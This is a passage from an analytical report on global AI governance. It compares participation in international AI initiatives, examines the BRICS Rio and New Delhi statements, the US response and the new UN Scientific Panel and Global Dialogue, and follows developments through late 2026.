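The best evidence for the leaders' complaint about representation comes from the UN's advisers, who counted how many states had taken part in a sample of seven AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven were the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) took part in all of them, while 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none. eTrade for all also gives the figure of 118.

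According to the full United Nations report, every country in the Western group had taken part in at least one initiative, but 48 of 54 countries in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean had taken part in none. Worldwide, another 44 states had joined only one or two.

The first number is less striking than it looks because the seven countries are the members of the G7 and one of the seven texts was a G7 statement, so hardly any other country could have endorsed them all. The figure of 118 does not have this problem, but the sample leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, which were open to far more governments. Governments that only endorsed principles also count the same as those that drafted them, so the gap in influence could be wider than the gap in endorsement.

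Most BRICS countries were not among the 118. Seven of the eleven belong to the G20, whose leaders welcomed principles based on the OECD's in June 2019. Brazil had been one of the first 42 countries to adopt the OECD principles the month before (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates attended the Bletchley summit, and all but Brazil and China are also listed in the Seoul ministers' statement. On this evidence, Brazil and India took part in at least three of the seven initiatives and China in at least two.

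So the leaders had a good case, but they made it mainly on behalf of other countries. BRICS is selective too, since 182 UN members had no vote on the Rio statement.

Other memberships make it harder still to draw a line between BRICS and the West:

- **Brazil** belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, which now works jointly with the OECD, and signed the Paris statement. It is not in the Hiroshima Friends Group, but was the only observer country at the group's meeting in March 2026.
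- **India** also belongs to the Partnership and signed in Paris. It is in the Friends Group, as are Indonesia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025).
- **China** signed in Paris but is not in the Friends Group.
- **Saudi Arabia** joined the OECD principles in June 2025, about two weeks before the Rio summit (Saudi Gazette, *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation*, 2025).

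The list of Paris signatories published by the AI Action Summit (2025) also includes South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia, but not Russia, Iran, Egypt, Ethiopia or Saudi Arabia.

BRICS members have since divided over a Chinese initiative as well. In July 2026, Brazil and China were among the 29 founders of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). India was not a founder, according to Starr's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (2026).

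### Universal membership or a smaller group

The UN's advisers argue that AI rules must be global to work, since harm crosses borders and governments might otherwise weaken their rules to compete. Groups that choose their members may therefore undermine their own aims, such as compatible rules and a shared understanding of safety, and may also neglect the concerns of those left out. The advisers say the major initiatives had largely passed over training data, access to computing power and help with building skills.

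They concede, however, that selectivity is "understandable at an early stage", while governments are still experimenting. Smaller groups can write statements faster. The summit governments went from a general warning at Bletchley to a list of dangerous capabilities in Seoul in about six months, while UN members were still negotiating the terms of the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue when the BRICS leaders met. The Seoul ministers could also draw on national AI safety institutes, and few developing countries have anything similar. These institutes planned to share test data and write common guidelines for testing.

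But drafting quickly did not guarantee results, as the missing thresholds in Paris showed. A UN forum also would not have to take over the technical work. The advisers wanted the panel to draw on research by the OECD and others, which would let a small group of institutes test models while many more governments discussed the findings.

There is a similar disagreement about who besides governments should take part. Rodrigues and colleagues, who write for the Brazilian digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, think BRICS could learn from the Freedom Online Coalition's commitment to dialogue with civil society. They also report a complaint from the Global South that each additional forum means more flights and visas, and that important conversations often happen in the corridors, where people following online cannot join in. Even an open meeting in Geneva is therefore much easier for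 some organisations to take part in than for others. This supports having fewer forums, as the BRICS leaders wanted, but it does not justify leaving civil society out of the ones that remain.

Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov (2026), in *Political and Legal Aspects of BRICS Cooperation*, see BRICS as attempting a "third path" between the approaches of Brussels and California. They say this path rests on an "overlapping consensus", meaning that governments with different systems can support the same principles for their own reasons. They identify the common ground as digital sovereignty and resistance to technological hegemony.

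This explains fairly well how eleven such different governments could sign one text, since it is easy to agree that every country may write its own rules without settling what those rules should be. It is less convincing as a description of a separate model of regulation, because much of the statement overlaps with the Paris text and the members do not agree on what digital sovereignty requires.

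### Western disagreements and the American reaction

Western governments were no more united. France, Germany, Japan and Canada signed the Paris statement alongside China, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation (DW, 2025). A British government spokesperson said the text offered too little of practical use on global governance (HRD, *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*). The United States had earlier signed the Council of Europe's convention but has not ratified it.

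Washington's public response to the Rio summit had little to do with AI. On 6 July 2025, the day the leaders adopted the statement, President Donald Trump threatened on social media to add a 10% tariff on any country that aligned with the "Anti-American policies of BRICS". He did not mention AI. The leaders had criticised unilateral tariffs in the Rio Declaration, and that probably irritated Washington more than the statement's guidelines on open-source models did.

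Three days later, Trump told Lula in a letter that Brazilian goods would face a 50% tariff. He cited the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, Brazilian court orders against American social media companies, and what he called an unfair trade relationship. The court orders concerned digital sovereignty, since they raised the question of whose law governs an American platform in Brazil. But they were about online speech, and the dispute over them began before the Rio statement, so it would be wrong to describe the tariff as punishment for Brazil's position on AI.

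The White House published America's AI Action Plan, a national strategy, on 23 July. Unlike the Rio statement, the plan covers military use. It also includes government evaluation of the most advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House and the BRICS leaders largely agree on open models, which both encourage.

The Rio statement and the American plan differ most on access and international rules. The Rio statement claims a right of access for every country. The American plan would sell chips, models and software as a package to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, and tighten export controls on rivals. It also accuses international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation, including the Western-led OECD and G7 as well as the UN, the forum BRICS prefers. Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the export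 programme on the day the plan was released. For a developing country short of chips, this was a more definite offer than anything in the Rio statement, but accepting it meant choosing a side.

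## What followed, from July 2025 to December 2026

In Rio, the BRICS leaders had promised to help start two UN bodies on AI and to press for their own guidelines in other forums. On 26 August 2025, seven weeks after the summit, the General Assembly approved the terms of both bodies without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

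### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

BRICS deserves only part of the credit. UN members had already committed to both bodies in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, and diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain, neither a BRICS member, led the talks on the terms. The Rio statement showed the negotiators that eleven governments, including China's and Russia's, wanted the work finished. The resolution appears to contain little, if anything, that only BRICS had asked for.

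The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publish a report every year, but they do not prescribe policy. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality, so the United States and China can hold at most four seats between them despite their computing power. The Secretary-General recommended the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

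One seat on the panel went to an Indian academic, according to the United Nations in India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. Like every other member, the professor does not speak for a government. The panel therefore lets researchers from developing countries help weigh the evidence, but BRICS cannot use it to present a common position.

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025, but in September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that Washington rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that when the Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026, the American delegation asked for a recorded vote and objected that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Secretary-General António Guterres argued that the panel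 would let all governments take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. No BRICS country voted against or abstained.

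At the same meeting, Uruguay's representative spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries. According to the United Nations, she regretted that anyone had called a vote and repeated the coalition's demand for international frameworks that include developing countries fairly. Nine BRICS members belong to the Group of 77 and China works alongside it, which leaves only Russia outside. BRICS governments already had a larger group making much the same case, with far more votes in the Assembly, so it is difficult to tell how much the Rio statement added.

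The panel published a preliminary report covering seven areas in July 2026. According to the United Nations, the members observe that governments are making consequential decisions based on conflicting evidence, some of which does not reflect local conditions. They also warn that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Bengio and Ressa described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, including those of countries that do not develop AI, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

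Governments discussed these findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The organisers had spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, civil society and individuals, according to the United Nations (2026). The programme's four themes were the opportunities and implications of AI, the gaps in access between countries, safety, and human rights.

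The BRICS leaders had put safety last among their nineteen guidelines and had left the phrase "human rights" out of the AI statement. Among the UN themes, safety and human rights ranked equally with access. The UN forum is open to every state, not just the eleven in BRICS, and this wider membership produced a more balanced agenda than the Rio text.

Despite the leaders' hopes, other initiatives have kept multiplying. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists several meetings within about six weeks, including the G7 summit in Évian, France, the Geneva dialogue and a summit of the International Telecommunication Union. At the G7, heads of government met executives from the leading AI companies, whose models raise the hardest questions, while the UN's strength was the number of governments it brought together. The second Global Dialogue is due in New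 York in May 2027, when the panel's next annual report should be ready.

### India's AI summit in February 2026

Two easily confused declarations from 2026 are named after New Delhi. BRICS leaders adopted one in September. The other came from the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February as the successor to the meetings in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The summit was not a BRICS event, although India held the BRICS presidency at the time.

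The February declaration had far wider support. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports 88 endorsements by 21 February, including those of the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The total later reached 91 countries and international organisations, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign the Paris text a year earlier.

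The participants declared that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits, according to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). They organised their cooperation around seven themes, which the Indian hosts called chakras. These include the "democratisation" of AI resources (wider access to what people need to build and use AI), access for social empowerment, and skills. They also undertook to respect national sovereignty.

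Washington endorsed a text on wider access only about a week after it had voted against the UN panel, probably because the text left it more control. No single government can edit a UN panel's findings, but a voluntary declaration lets each government decide what sharing means. The American plan to export chips, models and software to allies therefore fits easily under a heading such as democratisation.

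The February text is also the best evidence that the Rio position spread beyond BRICS, because it includes access and sovereignty, two of the main subjects in Rio, and most of the rich democracies accepted it. But the Paris text had already put access first, and India had influence over the February draft as host. The Rio statement may have strengthened a trend that was already well under way.

### BRICS from Brazil's presidency to India's

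The BRICS foreign ministers met on 26 September 2025. In a joint media statement, they committed to implementing the Rio decisions, including the one on AI (BRICS, 2025). They listed the AI statement alongside the texts on climate finance and on diseases linked to poverty. Brazil's presidency ended on 31 December, and India took over the next day.

The BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026, and for the second year running their meeting ended with a chair's statement instead of a joint one. On AI, the statement covers opportunities for growth and sustainable development and the need for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). The communications ministers met in Pune in August and also failed to agree on a joint text. Their failure was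 more awkward for digital policy because their ministries would have to carry out much of it, though the disagreement may not have been about AI.

The leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September and adopted a joint declaration on the first day, whereas the foreign ministers' meeting in May had produced only a chair's statement. On the Middle East, the leaders reaffirmed their "respective national positions", a formula that lets governments sign the same paragraph while disagreeing about its subject. The language on AI needed no such formula and closely resembles that of the chair's statement, which suggests that the foreign ministers had not been divided over AI.

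webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) gives a detailed account of the AI passages. The leaders called for cooperation to improve access to AI resources, promote trustworthy technology, encourage AI science and reduce risks. They wanted AI to serve economic growth and "social good" and to use energy efficiently. Most of these phrases match the themes of India's February summit, on which the leaders congratulated their host. Each presidency, it seems, writes about AI in its own vocabulary.

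The leaders also committed to implementing the Rio AI statement. India thus continued Brazil's project, but the published accounts contain no new deadlines or targets.

Compared with Rio, the New Delhi text has less on who should govern AI and more on where to use it. The leaders spread the subject across a general declaration:

- **Energy:** The leaders saw a role for AI in planning power systems, managing grids and integrating renewable energy. They welcomed principles on smart grids and took note of a plan for a digital centre on the subject.
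- **Finance:** They welcomed exchanges of experience on AI and cybersecurity, and stressed the value of annual cyber exercises for the financial sector.
- **Industry:** They noted the work of a BRICS centre that helps manufacturers, including small firms, to adopt digital production.
- **Copyright:** They again called for fair payment to right holders and for protection of their works when companies train AI, while respecting the needs of developing countries.
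- **Education and health:** They encouraged safe and ethical use of AI in education, and its use in preparing for health emergencies.

In the general part of the declaration, the leaders reaffirm the UN's central role in the international system and promise to promote human rights "for all", with respect for different national systems (English text in El Ciudadano, *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)*, 2026). They also object to governments deliberately withholding their assessed contributions, the payments each member owes to the UN budget. Any plan to govern AI through the UN depends on those payments.

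### Proposals from China and South Africa

Chinese President Xi Jinping proposed an open AI community for BRICS members, but the summit did not formally establish it. According to People's Daily Online's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New Delhi declaration, the leaders also only took note of a Chinese proposal for a digital ecosystem cooperation network with an information portal, diplomatic wording that acknowledges a proposal without endorsing it.

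The leaders responded more warmly to China's annual World AI Conference in Shanghai and the high-level governance meeting held with it, recognising the contribution of both to international cooperation. The same summary contains no endorsement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the Shanghai-based body that Brazil and China had helped to found two months earlier. The Chinese Communist Party's newspaper group would be very unlikely to have omitted such an endorsement.

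The new organisation is in tension with the leaders' stated wish in Rio to avoid duplication. Brazil could answer that the Rio text allows complementary forums, and that an organisation focused on practical cooperation might supply technology that the UN cannot.

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed a mechanism for independent scientific evaluation. It would come closer than Xi's idea to filling a gap in the Rio statement, which calls for independent audits but does not specify who should conduct them. It might overlap with the UN panel, though a body that tested AI systems itself would do different work, because the panel only synthesises existing research. Such a body would need laboratories, money, access to models, and members willing to accept unwelcome results about their own companies' products.

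Members' different ideas of digital sovereignty make any of these schemes difficult. A government that wants its own computing centre would be hard to persuade to share one, and a common pool of data would have to comply with several incompatible laws.

*Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026) discusses BRICS cooperation from a Chinese standpoint. Fudan University in Shanghai issued the report for a forum at the World AI Conference, where China promotes its own plans for AI cooperation. From that standpoint, differences among members look like obstacles to cooperation. Indian officials may see some of them as sensible protection against dependence on China, the only BRICS member with enough computing power to share. India is not among the founders of the Shanghai organisation, which is consistent with that view but does not prove it.

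### Chips, data and money

Access to AI was the part of the Rio statement that mattered most to poorer countries, and BRICS had made little visible progress on it by late 2026. The published accounts of the New Delhi declaration mention no shared computing facility, common pool of training data or AI fund. The BRICS science academies, in INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), still found AI capability concentrated in a few countries and firms and thought this was deepening the digital divide, as the leaders had complained in Rio.

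The most tangible result is the industrial centre, now operating, that BRICS set up with the UN's industrial development agency. It arranges exchanges on how manufacturers can use AI and other new technologies. These exchanges could help a small factory choose and install software, but the centre does not supply chips. The leaders also welcomed a discussion paper on AI and the green economy. They encouraged every member to nominate a national branch of the Institute of Future Networks, which was to host the AI study group Xi announced in 2023.

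They remained cautious on infrastructure. People's Daily Online reports that they recognised undersea cables as a basis for digital connections between their countries but supported only further dialogue and voluntary cooperation. This was perhaps realistic, given that the earlier BRICS cable was never built. They also backed the New Development Bank's growing role in financing infrastructure in developing countries. The bank could in principle lend for data centres and the power plants to run them, but the summary does not connect its work with AI.

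The leaders also did not directly challenge export controls. In the Chinese text, Xinhua's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), they condemn unilateral coercive measures that violate international law and argue that these measures, especially economic sanctions, deepen the digital divide. China and Russia could apply this to American restrictions on chips. But the paragraph does not mention chips, so a country that wants to buy American hardware can sign it without starting a dispute with the United States.

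Brazil kept to its existing policy through these months. It belongs to both the Shanghai organisation and the Global Partnership on AI, which gives it more than one possible source of technology and expertise. The October 2026 general election did not immediately change who made Brazil's policy, because the next presidential term begins on 5 January 2027. By then China will have taken over the BRICS presidency from India and will be able to put its own AI proposals back on the agenda.
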